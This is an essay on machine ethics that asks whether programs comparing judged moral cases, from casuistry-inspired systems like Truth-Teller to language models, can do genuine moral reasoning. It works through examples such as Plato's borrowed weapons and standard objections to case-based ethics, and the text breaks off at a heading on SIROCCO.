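# Can computational simulation of moral cases support machine moral reasoning?

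## Moral cases, moral reasons and what it means to simulate them

Machine ethics is the study of how to build computer systems that take account of right and wrong. Some of these systems work from moral cases. Their builders describe situations in which somebody acts, record a judgment about whether each act was right, and have the system compare new situations with the stored ones or learn a pattern from them. The systems range from small programs with a few dozen hand-written cases to large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and can answer moral questions in ordinary prose. When either kind of system gives the judgment a thoughtful person would give, it may have reproduced that judgment without anything corresponding to the reasons behind it, so the judgment alone does not show that the system used moral reasoning.

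*Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (Guarini, 2011) gives two motives for building computational models of moral reasoning. The first is that autonomous weapons, and robots that look after old people or children, need enough "ethical sensitivity" to deal with human beings. The second is to understand better how humans reason about ethics. These motives call for different standards. A nursing home might accept a robot that reliably acts acceptably, however it decides what to do, but philosophers can learn about moral reasoning from a model only if something like reasoning goes on inside it.

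### Cases, verdicts and reasons

A moral case is a description of a situation and an act, usually paired with a verdict, which is an overall judgment of the act such as "permissible" or "impermissible". A moral reason is a fact that counts for or against the act, and other such facts can outweigh it. If someone has promised to meet a friend, the promise is a reason to turn up. It is still a reason when the only way to prevent a serious accident is to miss the meeting, but the reason to prevent the accident outweighs it.

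That example comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, whose view Henry Richardson describes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Reasoning* (2003). Ross called a duty "prima facie" if it holds unless something outweighs it. He thought one aspect of an act is enough to ground a prima facie duty, while a person's actual duty depends on all the act's aspects. Similarly, a reason depends on one feature of a case, while a verdict depends on the whole case. Ross could see no general rules for working out which of two conflicting duties is more stringent.

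Richardson treats moral reasoning as a kind of practical reasoning, so it aims at deciding what to do and, if it succeeds, ends in an intention. He describes reasoning as active or explicit thinking in which someone, responsibly guided by an assessment of the reasons, tries to reach a well-supported answer to a well-defined question. His account excludes much of machine ethics, because many programs evaluate what a character in a story did and never act on the result. A looser definition drops only the requirement of an intention: moral reasoning is reaching a view on what to do, or on what someone ought to do, by identifying and weighing moral reasons.

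A good part of moral reasoning is identifying the reasons, which must happen before they can be weighed. Richardson's running example is a student in occupied Paris who asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or leave to join the Free French forces in England. The student had already picked out these two claims on him, and gave no such importance to eating French cheese or wearing a uniform. Sartre himself told the story to cast doubt on whether reasoning could settle such a question.

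### The borrowed weapon

The best-known moral case of this sort comes from Plato's *Republic*, written some 2,400 years ago. An old man named Cephalus says that the chief use of wealth is to let a good man die without having cheated anyone and without debts to gods or men. Socrates asks whether justice, then, is simply telling the truth and paying back what one has received. Suppose a man takes weapons from a friend who is in his right mind, and the friend later goes mad and demands them back. Socrates says everyone would agree that the man should neither return the weapons nor be strictly truthful with someone in that state. Cephalus agrees at once. Paul Shorey, who translated the dialogue, notes that returning a deposit was the typical example of just conduct in antiquity because banks were rare.

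In the ordinary case, the owner is sane, and the borrower should return the weapons because they belong to the owner and he has asked for them. That reason is also present in the madman's case, although the verdict is different. Socrates gets his next partner, Polemarchus, to agree that what the madman deposited is still "due to him in a sense".

The opposite can happen too. In a variation that is not in Plato, the owner is sane, but the borrower has found out that the owner stole the weapons from a neighbour. Again the borrower should not hand them back, this time because of the neighbour's claim rather than anybody's state of mind. A file that recorded only verdicts would hold "returning the weapons: impermissible" twice. But if the madman recovers, the borrower should give him his weapons, whereas an improvement in the thief's health would not change the verdict in the theft case. A system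 that had stored only the two verdicts would have no way to detect this difference, though somebody who grasped the reasons would see it immediately.

Plato's version is also hard to use as data because Socrates never gives the reason for his verdict. The reason may be that returning the weapons is dangerous, though the madman makes no threat and readers have to infer the danger. It may instead be that a demand from someone out of his mind lacks the authority that an owner's demand usually has. Polemarchus leans towards harm when Socrates presses him, accepting that a man who returns a deposit of gold does not render what is due if the return would injure a friend. Both explanations support keeping the weapons, but they may lead to different verdicts in other cases. Suppose the madman asks for his cloak on a cold night. If danger was the reason for keeping the weapons, the borrower should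 return the cloak. If the reason was that the demand lacked authority, it is much less clear that he should. A learner who has only the verdict about the weapons must guess which explanation is right. Some formal accounts of precedent avoid the guess by requiring each decided case to come with its reason, which the decision then ranks above the reasons on the other side.

### Three things called simulation

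A computer can simulate a moral case by representing the situation, by reproducing a judge's verdicts on it and similar ones, or by reproducing the steps by which a judge weighs the reasons. Writers on machine ethics call all three "simulation".

Representation means putting the situation into a form that a program can process. White, who writes on how to model morality, defines a model as a representation of the salient aspects of a system, but it is difficult to decide which aspects are salient. Medieval Catholic casuists tried to solve this problem with a checklist. They asked where, when, why, how, by what means, to whom and by whom a person did the act, in the hope that full answers would contain every feature that mattered. A programmer's coding scheme also sets out which features to record, though it aims to be less complete. If the scheme has no slot for the owner's sanity, the program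 cannot distinguish Plato's case from the ordinary one, however it processes them afterwards.

Usually a person has filled in the slots beforehand. Briggs (2012), in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, argues that a robot that can reason correctly about a tidy ethical problem still lacks two abilities it needs to behave well. It must solve a moral version of the frame problem, which roughly means telling which of the countless facts about a situation bear on the task. It must also infer the beliefs and intentions of the people it works with. Briggs uses a deliberately simple setting and simple ethical rules, and even there, obeying the rules requires surprisingly complex abilities.

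To reproduce verdicts, a program only has to match outputs. Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues write that Moral Coppélia, a program that combines ethical theory with simulated emotion and personality, can reproduce the verdicts of medical ethicists and health judges in real-life cases. Sterner (2012), in *Agent-based computer simulation and ethics*, points out that if the aim is only to predict an outcome, a simulation can be judged by its reliability, and its structure need not correspond to the real process. By that test, though, a lookup table of a court's past rulings would simulate the court flawlessly on those cases, even though it could not decide a new one.

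Atkinson and Bench-Capon try to simulate something closer to the weighing itself. They treat moral reasoning as working out what ought to be done in a particular situation, a process from which general norms may emerge. They describe a program that simulates this reasoning using argumentation schemes, or stock patterns of argument. In the case of the borrowed weapons, such a program would count the owner's claim as a reason to return them and the danger as a reason to keep them. It would give the danger more weight and keep the weapons until the owner recovered, then return them. The considerations would have to actually determine the program's answer, but it would not have to copy the human brain or go through them in the order a person would.

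(*Simulation* has yet another use in this literature. *Simulation Ethics* is about artificial agents that develop traits such as guilt, tolerance and reciprocity, and judged cases play no special part in that.)

For a machine to reason morally from cases, its simulation has to weigh reasons correctly, which requires an adequate representation of the cases. Matching verdicts are fairly weak evidence of correct weighing, because different sets of reasons can produce the same verdicts over a long run of cases. More modestly, a program might support moral reasoning without doing any itself, by finding the right earlier cases and leaving the weighing to a person.

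Copying human judges faithfully is also the wrong goal if the judges reason badly. Richardson reports research in which people could give no defence of their moral intuitions, and in which the order of hypothetical cases swayed how people judged them, even when those people were professional philosophers. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he observed that an oddity in how people think can be read either as a fact about moral reasoning or as a failure to engage in it, and that the data do not settle which reading is correct. Reproducing the order effects would make a machine model people more accurately but reason less well about morality.

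### Casuistry, and why builders turn to cases

Casuistry is the practice of settling a hard case by comparing it with clearer cases already judged. Richardson's example is whether contracts for surrogate motherhood are more like agreements with babysitters, which are clearly acceptable, or agreements with prostitutes, which are not clearly so. The answer depends on whether payment for childcare or payment for the intimate use of a body is the more relevant feature. Renaissance Catholic and Talmudic scholars built elaborate systems on such comparisons. The word later came to mean clever excuse-making, and the method itself faces serious philosophical objections, but Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived it in 1988 with *The Abuse of Casuistry*. They argued that moral understanding lies first of all in recognizing clear examples of cruelty or kindness, truth-telling or lying, which even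 a small child "knows at a glance". The computer version keeps the clear examples in a case base, the stock of judged cases that a system consults or learns from.

One attraction of reasoning from cases is that people often agree on a case while disagreeing on principles. In *Equity and Principles*, Toulmin (1982) describes seeing this in the mid-1970s, when he worked with a national commission that the United States Congress had set up to advise on the ethics of experiments on human subjects. Five of its eleven members were scientists, and the rest were lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. Many onlookers expected them to disagree, but in almost every instance they came close to agreement, even on details, provided they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with easier classes. When they asked which principles justified the result, the Catholics gave Catholic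 principles and the humanists gave humanist ones. Toulmin concluded that they were surer of their particular judgments than of the principles supposed to justify them.

This is one insider's recollection of one committee. The National Academies, in a discussion of ethics commissions, cite it as an example of how people who start from different moral and religious premises can still reach the same position. But they also note that the same commission produced the Belmont Report, which they describe as developing the general moral principles on which its recommendations rested, so the commissioners were evidently able to arrive at principles as well.

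Agreement of this kind could give a builder a case base that people of many persuasions will accept. But if contributors agree on verdicts and disagree about the reasons for them, the simplest thing to record is the verdict, and the reasons are lost. Some of those reasons could be kept, because contributors may share them even when they disagree about deeper principles. A Catholic and a humanist can both hold that a five-year-old's inability to give proper consent counts against an experiment, and differ only over the principle that explains why. Mid-level reasons like this one could be recorded alongside the verdicts.

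The other attraction is that exceptionless rules are very hard to write. For the sake of argument, Guarini treats "killing is wrong" as a rule without exceptions. Under this rule, if Jill kills Jack, she does wrong even if Jack was attacking her. Guarini contrasts this with a contributory standard, a rule that specifies only whether a feature counts for or against an act. Under a contributory standard, the killing counts against Jill's act, the self-defence counts in its favour, and the verdict depends on which outweighs the other. One can instead add a self-defence clause to the exceptionless rule, but that clause will need exceptions of its own.

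Toulmin tells a story about such patching. A disabled young woman whose social security payments did not cover her rent and food began running a telephone answering service from her bed. When the local office heard of the income, it cut her benefits and ordered her to repay some of what she had received. She later took her own life. The television reporter who told the story said there should be a rule to prevent this kind of thing. Toulmin was struck that he asked for one more rule rather than the discretion to bend the existing ones. A case base seems to offer a way out, because its keepers can add a hard case without redrafting everything else. Particularists, who hold that moral judgment does not depend on general principles, would say that redrafting the rules could not have worked anyway.

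### Kinds of evidence

Philosophical argument can address whether judged cases could ever settle a new one, or whether every comparison relies on an unstated principle about which similarities matter. If every comparison does rely on such a principle, the objection applies to all case-based systems, however well they perform. Working programs can show that a machine is able to compare cases, but this leaves open how much of the moral work programmers did by hand when they coded the cases. Formal results about precedent prove exactly what a set of past decisions commits a consistent reasoner to and what it leaves undecided, assuming the relevant features and reasons are already known.

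In training experiments, the system must find the relevant features itself. These experiments can show whether what it learns carries over to unfamiliar cases, and whether it learns more when it is given reasons along with the verdicts. Behavioural tests of language models use trained models and change the cases one feature at a time. In the case of the borrowed weapons, a tester would make the owner sane again, or replace the weapons with a cloak, and leave the rest of the story unchanged. If the model's answer changes with a morally irrelevant detail, or stays the same when the relevant fact changes, the model was not responding to the reason. A pass is harder to interpret, because the training text may have included similar cases.

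## Philosophical arguments on whether cases can settle what to do

Critics of casuistry object that comparing cases requires a view about which similarities matter, and that ruling out one act does not show which other act to choose. They also object that a record of past judgments shows only what people thought, and that some of those judgments are mistaken or conflict with each other. A program with a case base faces the same objections. Much of the debate comes from medical ethics, where hospital staff want an answer about a particular patient and have little use for a theory.

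### Which likenesses matter

The relevance objection runs as follows:

1. Any two cases are alike in countless respects and differ in countless others.
2. Only some of these respects bear on the verdict, and a list of cases with their verdicts does not mark which ones.
3. So nobody can carry a verdict over from one case to another without a prior view of which respects matter.

Counting shared features makes the first premise more exact. The story of the borrowed weapons includes four cases: the sane owner's weapons, the madman's weapons, the stolen weapons and the madman's cloak. If a feature is any way of dividing these cases into those that have it and those that lack it, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 features. Any two cases share four features, both lack another four, and differ on the remaining eight. By this count, the madman's cloak is exactly as close to the stolen weapons as to the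 madman's weapons. One case is closer to a second than to a third only if someone gives some features more weight than others.

Everyday resemblance does not give the right weights. The philosopher Peter Singer compared rescuing a drowning child from a nearby pond, which would ruin the rescuer's suit, with donating to save a child starving abroad. He argued that the two cases are morally alike, despite looking completely different, because in both someone can prevent a death by giving up something minor.

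Jonsen and Toulmin answer that casuists always start from a paradigm, a case so clear that nobody seriously disputes the verdict, and arrange other cases in a taxonomy by how far they depart from it. *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics* (Jonsen, 1991) adds a preliminary step, morphology, in which the casuist identifies the structure of the case and the forms of argument that recur in cases of its kind.

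In *Principles and Particularity* (1994), Arras gives an example from research ethics in which the paradigm is the Nazi doctors' hypothermia experiments, which were plainly wrong. The director of a nursing home wants to study why patients with Alzheimer's disease refuse to eat, but the patients cannot give informed consent. The casuist compares the two cases point by point. The Nazis exposed enslaved prisoners to lethal cold in a death camp, whereas the director would film patients at their meals, with their families' consent, in a regulated home where an ethics committee oversees the research. The study may differ enough from the paradigm to be acceptable without the patients' own consent.

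This is a sensible way to think about the study, but the casuist chose the points of comparison with harm and consent already in mind. Nobody asks, for example, whether the two sets of researchers spoke the same language. Arras concludes that a casuist needs norms of moral relevance, stated or not, to place a case in one line of precedents rather than another.

Carson Strong, a medical ethicist, defends casuistry against five common complaints, including that its conclusions depend on which paradigm the casuist happens to pick. He argues that four of the five fail against Jonsen's version, which compares a case with a single paradigm and a line of related cases. He thinks all five fail against his own version, which uses two or more paradigms.

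A second paradigm case helps. Suppose parents refuse, on religious grounds, a cancer treatment that gives their daughter an even chance of survival. In one clear case, parents refuse a blood transfusion that would almost certainly save their child, and doctors should override them. In another, parents refuse a painful treatment that has almost no chance of working, and doctors should respect their decision. A casuist has to say what separates the two clear cases, presumably the chance of success and the burden on the child, and can then place the new case between them. Yet the clear cases may also differ in the parents' religion, the child's age and the cost of treatment, so the opposite verdicts narrow down which feature is relevant but don't settle it. *Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts* replies to Strong that his method works much like specification,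 in which an ethicist makes a general principle more concrete until it fits the case, and that every account of applied ethics needs some such method.

A further difficulty is that a feature may matter in one comparison and not in another. Richardson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a pair of cases that James Rachels invented. A greedy man will inherit the family house if his young cousin dies before him. In the first case he finds the boy unconscious in the bath and turns on the tap to drown him. In the second the water is already running, and he sits back and lets the boy drown. Rachels saw no moral difference between the cases and took this to undercut the general distinction between killing and letting die. But it could still matter whether a doctor stops a treatment or gives a lethal injection. Shelly Kagan named this kind of mistake the additive fallacy,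 and he concluded that anyone who reasons from cases needs a theory of how features interact. (Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another.)

Paradigms and taxonomies therefore do not defeat the relevance objection. They are a good way to organize a view about what matters, and they can help a person discover that she holds one, but she must already have part of that view to compare cases.

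### Whether an analogy hides a rule

If every comparison relies on a view about relevance, perhaps a rule does all the work and the earlier case is only decoration. The legal philosopher Scott Brewer defended a version of this idea in 1996. On his account, a lawyer who argues by analogy looks at the earlier case, conjectures a rule that would explain its result, checks whether the rule has a good rationale, and then applies it to the new case by deduction. Applied to a madman who wants his axe back, the last step looks like this:

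1. Nobody should return a dangerous object to an owner who is out of his mind.
2. The axe is dangerous, and its owner is out of his mind.
3. So the borrower should not return the axe.

The case of the borrowed weapons helped somebody find the rule, but it appears nowhere in the argument.

Guarini rejects this reading of moral analogies. On his non-deductive version, the borrower argues that certain features made it right to keep the weapons, that the case of the axe has those features too, and that he should therefore keep the axe. Neither premise states a rule for all cases. Someone could accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, for example because the madman's family is trapped in a burning house and needs the axe to break down the door. Guarini also points out that similarity comes in degrees, so an analogy can be strong or weak, while a rule of Brewer's kind either applies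 or does not.

Brewer's side can reply that the burning house shows only that the first rule was badly drafted, and that adding "except in an emergency" would repair it. This is partly right. Anyone who gives different verdicts on two cases ought to be able to point to a difference between them, and someone can always write that difference into a rule. Some rule fits any finite set of consistent verdicts, even if it is only a long list of the cases. But being able to write a rule afterwards does not show that the borrower was using it. He found the analogy with the weapons convincing before he had thought about fires, and he could change his mind about the fire without a complete list of exceptions.

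People seem to follow some rules that they cannot state. In the trolley cases that Kumar and May discuss in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, most people accept pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but condemn pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Kumar and May think people are unconsciously applying rules, perhaps against battery or against using a person as a means. This supports Brewer's account as a description of some moral judgments, but it doesn't show whether the rules are complete enough to yield a verdict by deduction.

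The borrower needs only a contributory standard, for example that an owner's madness counts against obeying his demand. This standard is general, so Brewer is right that the comparison depends on more than the two cases. But it does not entail a verdict, because other reasons may outweigh the owner's madness. The earlier case is still useful because it shows that madness and danger together were enough to outweigh the owner's claim in circumstances much like these.

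### Whether principles do any better

Casuists often reply to their critics that applying principles takes judgment too. Arras gives several examples. In one, a doctor lies to a patient to lift his spirits. The principle that lying to patients is wrong seems to settle that she did wrong, but she could appeal to the principle that she should benefit her patients. The first principle seems decisive because medical ethicists have already decided, after a long struggle, that honesty takes priority in this sort of case.

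Even a single plausible principle, such as "Act in the patient's best interests," may be unclear when applied to a severely impaired newborn. Someone who thinks that biological life is always a benefit will read it as a reason to keep treating. Someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, or who cares most about human dignity, may read it differently. What is going on in a case may also be unclear. Arras recalls a burn patient who asked doctors to let him die. The legal scholar Robert Burt suggested that the request may have been the patient's way of asking whether the people around him still cared about him. If Burt was right, a doctor who mechanically applied the principle of autonomy would have made a terrible mistake. Kumar and May add that vague principles make rationalization easy, because people can read them strictly when they already disapprove of something.

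The counter-charge is correct, but it does not show that cases are enough. If every application of a principle needed a second principle to guide it, the second would need a third, and nobody would ever reach a decision. At some point a person has to recognize that a principle fits the situation. Principles therefore cannot settle hard cases without judgment, which is compatible with the claim that cases cannot settle them without some general view of what is relevant. Even a vague principle has one advantage over a bare verdict, because it names a consideration. Somebody who reads "best interests" knows to ask about the baby's interests rather than the hospital's reputation.

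### What a recorded verdict is worth

The authority objection rests on the gap between what people judge and what is right:

1. A stored verdict records that somebody judged an act to be permissible or impermissible.
2. Somebody's judging an act permissible or impermissible does not make it so.
3. So a store of verdicts does not, by itself, establish what anyone ought to do.

Courts avoid this problem because the legal system gives decisions authority over later cases, so a judge may have to follow a precedent that she thinks mistaken. Richardson draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who describes how law requires consistency with past decisions while allowing lawyers to argue that a new case is different. Morality has no such institution. If a hospital committee wronged a patient in 1985, today's committee has no duty to treat a similar patient the same way.

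The best reply is that casuists follow the verdict on the Nazi experiments because it is correct, not because somebody recorded it. As Arras notes, most people would reject a moral theory that approved of the experiments. On this view, the record is evidence about what is right, and its value depends on how good the judges were. Nobody needs to investigate the judges in the Nazi case, but someone who builds a case base from strangers' quick answers to difficult questions needs some reason to trust those answers.

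The authority objection also gives no reason to prefer principles, because a written principle, like a judged case, records what somebody accepted. Some hard-line casuists make a similar argument against principles, saying that principles merely summarize past judgments and so cannot guide new ones. Arras replies that those judgments were about what is valuable, so a summary of them is too. The principle that it is generally wrong to reveal a patient's secrets may have grown out of past cases, but it still gives a nurse a reason to keep a new patient's secrets. Judged cases can guide new decisions for the same reason, since they also record judgments about what is valuable. The authority objection therefore succeeds only against someone who treats the existence of a record as a reason to obey it.

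### Bad and conflicting intuitions

The third objection is that verdicts reached by comparison with people's judgments about cases deserve little trust, because even honest and careful people make mistakes. Their judgments shift with irrelevant details and vary from person to person, and a method that takes these judgments as fixed will pass on their errors. Conflicting verdicts in a case base make the problem worse, because the answer to a new case may depend on which old case happens to be slightly closer.

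Some of the evidence for the first premise has turned out to be weak. Researchers reported that people made harsher moral judgments after tasting a bitter drink or smelling something foul. Kumar and May point to a meta-analysis of published and unpublished studies that found the effect was tiny at best and probably a result of publication bias. They also question the finding that people condemn "harmless" taboo violations, such as protected sex between adult siblings, without being able to say why. Later studies found that these judgments depend partly on the risk of harm, so people may have a reason they cannot put into words. Plain disagreements and the order effects that Richardson reports still need an answer.

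The usual philosophical answer is reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method for bringing judgments and principles into agreement. According to Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it starts with "considered" judgments, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, calm, and have nothing to gain from the result. Rawls also excluded judgments that people make hesitantly, which Knight shows could backfire. Someone with far-right commitments may feel some pull towards equality and liberty, but only uncertainly. If he discards those judgments at the start, he loses the ones most likely to correct the rest.

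The person then looks for principles that explain the remaining judgments. If a principle and a judgment conflict, she can give up either one. Kumar and May describe an experiment in which this happened on a small scale. Participants tended to agree strongly that, in matters of life and death, one should always do whatever saves the most lives. They became less confident in this principle after reading about a surgeon who kills one person and uses his organs to save five. Someone else might keep the principle and decide that the surgeon acted rightly.

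In a narrow reflective equilibrium, a person's principles only organize the moral judgments she began with. Rawls preferred a wide one, in which she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories on topics such as personal identity. Norman Daniels added that the background theories need support of their own. If she accepts a theory only because it fits her judgments about justice, she cannot cite it as extra evidence for those judgments.

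Wide reflective equilibrium is a good answer to the charge that casuists must treat every intuition as fixed. It does not guarantee a correct result, because principles and theories affect the outcome only if the person finds them convincing. A calm, well-informed bigot might consider every argument and remain a bigot. The method makes this less likely, since he has to face arguments he would rather avoid, but Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every relevant argument.

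Reflective equilibrium also allows a principle to overturn a judgment about a case, so cases are no longer the only source of guidance. Mackler (1992) welcomes this in *Cases and Judgments in Ethical Reasoning*. After examining Jonsen and Toulmin's casuistry and a rival version by Baruch Brody, Mackler concludes that both need a greater role for general norms, with no fixed order of priority between norms and judgments about cases.

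### Working through an inconsistency

People can also use their judgment about one case to correct their judgment about another, without first stating a principle. Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this moral consistency reasoning. It applies when someone responds in opposite ways to two cases but sees no morally relevant difference between them. A more elaborate method, Consistency Reasoning Casuistry, combines this reasoning with the practice of common-law judges, who draw a rule from each decision and apply it to later cases.

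Campbell's main example comes from occupied Norway. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed, snow-blind and near death, at a family's door. The family nursed him, but the Nazis would murder them all if they found out. The method would handle the mother's decision like this:

1. She describes the case and identifies the question, which is whether to surrender a stranger when sheltering him puts her family in mortal danger. Her first answer is that they must surrender him.
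2. Her son Marius asks what a family in Oslo should do if he were the fugitive at their door. She is repelled by the thought that they might hand him over.
3. She looks for a relevant difference between the cases. Marius is her son, but he would be a stranger to the family in Oslo, just as Jan is a stranger to hers. If she finds no other difference, she feels the inconsistency and wants to remove it.
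4. She can now revise whichever judgment seems less tenable, or suggest a new difference and test it on further cases. She changes her mind about Jan.
5. She draws a tentative rule from the decision: a family should accept the danger if that is the only way to help someone whose life is under threat through no fault of his own, provided there is a good chance that the family will survive.
6. She applies the rule. The family should shelter Jan as long as they have a good chance of keeping him hidden.

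The search for differences in step 4 can take several rounds. Singer's readers might say that the drowning child has only one possible rescuer, while many people could help the starving child. Singer answered by imagining other people at the pond who do nothing. If the passer-by must still save the child, the number of possible rescuers does not justify different verdicts in the two cases.

A later decision can change the rule from step 5, within limits that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz set out for precedents. It may narrow the rule only by adding a condition, and the narrower rule must still justify the original decision. Suppose another fugitive arrives when a neighbour could hide him much more safely. The family could add the condition that nobody else is better placed to help, assuming this was also true when they sheltered Jan. They could not add that the fugitive must be a relative,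 because the rule would no longer justify sheltering Jan.

This procedure is much better than treating stored verdicts as final, but step 4 is its weak point. The mother could also have become consistent by deciding that the family in Oslo should hand over Marius, and Campbell acknowledges that she might have said so. An inconsistency shows that she needs to change at least one of the two judgments, or that she has missed a difference between the cases, but she needs a further reason to know which. Whom she sees as one of her own people may also matter. She came to see Jan as a boy like Marius, whereas a family that regarded Jan as an outsider might have thought this a relevant difference. Someone could challenge that thought with another pair of cases, but the family would again have to judge which response to keep. Consistency reasoning can therefore expose mistakes in a case base, but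 correcting them requires a view about what matters.

### From a verdict to a choice

The last objection is simple:

1. A verdict that an act is impermissible removes that act from the options.
2. Often more than one other option remains.
3. So the verdict often does not determine what to do.

Arras describes Mr Jones, a patient at a public hospital in the Bronx who has a dangerous, drug-resistant form of tuberculosis and keeps leaving his room to wander the corridors and lobby. Suppose the hospital's case base contains a close match, with the verdict that staff may not let an infectious patient wander freely. That leaves three options: the staff could lock him in his room, take him on supervised walks in a mask, or move him to an isolation unit in another city. The stored verdict gives them no reason to prefer any of these.

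More verdicts would help. For example, it might have been wrong in another past case to lock a patient in when supervised walks would have protected everyone else. If walks would be safe enough here, that verdict rules out locking the door and leaves the walks and the transfer. If both are permissible, the staff can meet their moral obligations by choosing whichever is more convenient. This is the best reply to the objection, because moral reasoning often ends with several acceptable options. But it depends on knowing that the remaining options are permissible, and the lack of a verdict against the transfer does not show that. It may be that nobody has yet considered moving a patient away from the only relative who visits him.

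A builder could record comparisons between options instead of verdicts on single acts. If past cases favour the walks over both the locked door and the transfer, the choice is clear. But comparisons from different cases can form a circle. One committee might have chosen walks over a transfer because the patient's family lived nearby, another might have chosen a transfer over a locked door because it left the patient freer, and a third might have chosen a locked door over walks because the patient kept taking off his mask. Each decision could have been right, but together they leave no option that beats the other two. To break the circle, the staff have to ask which of these reasons apply to Mr Jones and how strong they are. Formal work on precedent proves that even a consistent case base can leave a new case open.

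The list of options may be too short. Arras complains that early case studies in medical ethics were usually a few paragraphs long and left out how patients understood their own situation. He deliberately summarizes Mr Jones's case in this way, without explaining why Mr Jones leaves his room. If Mr Jones goes down to the lobby to telephone his daughter, a telephone by his bed might solve the problem.

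Some choices remain hard even when the case is fully described. Sartre's student thought he had good reason both to stay with his mother and to fight. His two judgments are not inconsistent in Campbell and Kumar's sense, because the two claims on him are different and he has no mistaken judgment to correct. Under Consistency Reasoning Casuistry, he would look for narrower versions of his duties to his family and his country that no longer conflict. Raz's conditions would exclude some versions, but several would probably remain, and he would have to choose among them by deciding which duty mattered more in his situation.

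### Cases alone and cases with reasons

Of the four objections, only the one about relevance defeats the claim that cases and verdicts can guide an agent by themselves. However many paradigm cases an agent has, it still needs a view about which features count. People also need such a view to correct an inconsistent pair of judgments or apply an old comparison to a new choice. A modest view made up of contributory standards is enough, and people may learn many of these standards by thinking about cases. The authority objection defeats only the crude assumption that a verdict binds because it has been recorded. The objection about intuitions defeats the use of verdicts that nobody may revise, although the methods for revising them can still produce judgments that are coherent but mistaken. The objection about the gap between verdict and choice defeats a case base that merely labels single acts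 as forbidden. If the builder also records the reasons and the alternatives, an agent can use them to weigh the remaining options, but it still has to recognize those reasons in a new case.

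## Programs that compare written-out moral cases

From the mid-1990s, researchers built programs that compared moral cases written in a formal notation. A person first turned each story into a list of people, acts, relationships and reasons, and the program worked from that list. These programs are now historical demonstrations, since language models can read the original stories. But anyone can inspect their notation and rules to distinguish the program's work from the work already done by the person who wrote down the case.

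Bruce McLaren, a computer scientist who worked on two of these programs, explains in his chapter *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) that machine moral reasoning looked hard partly because ethical principles are too abstract to apply easily by formal deduction. He adds that philosophers disagree about which theory is best, and that every theory needs simplifying assumptions before a computer can use it. Comparing cases seemed to offer some progress without settling these disagreements first.

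### Truth-Teller

*Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes a program that compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. McLaren and Ashley had in mind Carson Strong's version of casuistry, in which the casuist places a new case among several paradigms, but they built only the step that compares one case with another.

One pair of cases involves Victor and Terry. Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to ignore it.

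For each story, an encoder recorded who might tell the truth, who would hear it, who else it would affect, and which of about 80 kinds of relationship connected these people. The encoder also recorded the reasons for telling the truth and for staying silent. Victor has four reasons to speak: his client's right to information as a consumer, the client's right to know about Victor's inexperience, the risk of future harm to the client, and the goodwill that honesty might earn Victor. His reasons for silence are money and professional status. Terry's reasons to speak are to set the children an example of honesty and to uphold the rules for the other teams. His reasons for silence are the team's competitive advantage and Sammie's feelings.

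The program then goes through four phases:

1. *Alignment.* It looks for reasons that match. No reason of Victor's is identical to one of Terry's, but the client's right to disclosure and the rules of the game both come under "fairness" in the program's hierarchy of reasons, so it pairs them. Terry's wish to set an example has no partner, and the program marks it as a difference.
2. *Qualification.* It labels each reason by the trust and duty between the people involved, the seriousness of the consequences, and whether the reason is altruistic and backed by a principle. Victor's disclosure reason gets "high" for trust and duty because he is advising a client. Terry's fairness reason gets "average" because he owes the players on other teams less. The other labels are the same.
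3. *Marshalling.* It selects the similarities and differences worth reporting. Victor and Terry share general reasons both for and against telling the truth, so the program treats the dilemmas as comparable and collects arguments that each man has the stronger case for honesty.
4. *Interpretation.* It writes these arguments in English.

In the qualification phase, one reason counts as stronger than another if its consequences are more serious, or if it ranks higher on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and lower on none. Victor's fairness reason is therefore stronger than Terry's. On Terry's side, the program lists three points: he can set an example for children, his team probably gains little from Sammie's extra three months, and his reasons for honesty are all principled and unselfish, whereas Victor may be hoping for goodwill.

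The program does not output a judgment about what either man should do. Its definition of strength also leaves many pairs of reasons unranked, for example when one involves more trust and the other is more altruistic. Stopping there is reasonable, because nobody had given the program a way to trade trust against altruism, but the reader has to do the last part of the weighing.

The comparison changes with the second case, in which a man who has murdered two of his three ex-wives asks Josh where the third one lives. Josh recognizes the man from the newspaper. When the program compares Victor with Josh, it first states that a life is at stake in Josh's case, and it reports that the two dilemmas are hard to compare. It doesn't go on to discuss whether Victor or Josh has more reason to be honest.

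Five ethicists graded the program's work from 1 to 10, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. In the first experiment, they read 20 comparisons that the program had written about randomly chosen pairs of cases, along with one by a graduate student in medical ethics and one by a law professor. They knew that people had written some of the texts, but not which ones or how many. In the second, they gave a single set of grades to five comparisons between Victor's case and others.

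| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by the program | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by the program, all about Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Two of the program's texts beat the weaker human text on all three measures. This is a modest success, because two human texts are far too few for a comparison and the people wrote about different pairs of cases. One of the five graders was Strong, whose method inspired the work. Several graders complained that the texts contained no "what if" questions, and some doubted the program's more abstract matches, such as treating professional status and financial gain as the same kind of benefit.

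The grades also depend on work that the encoder did beforehand. Victor's story is three sentences long and mentions neither goodwill nor professional status, so somebody had to think of these reasons and enter them before the program could begin. The program then did a real part of moral reasoning by determining which of the listed reasons corresponded, which were stronger and which differences deserved a mention.

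### SIROCCO

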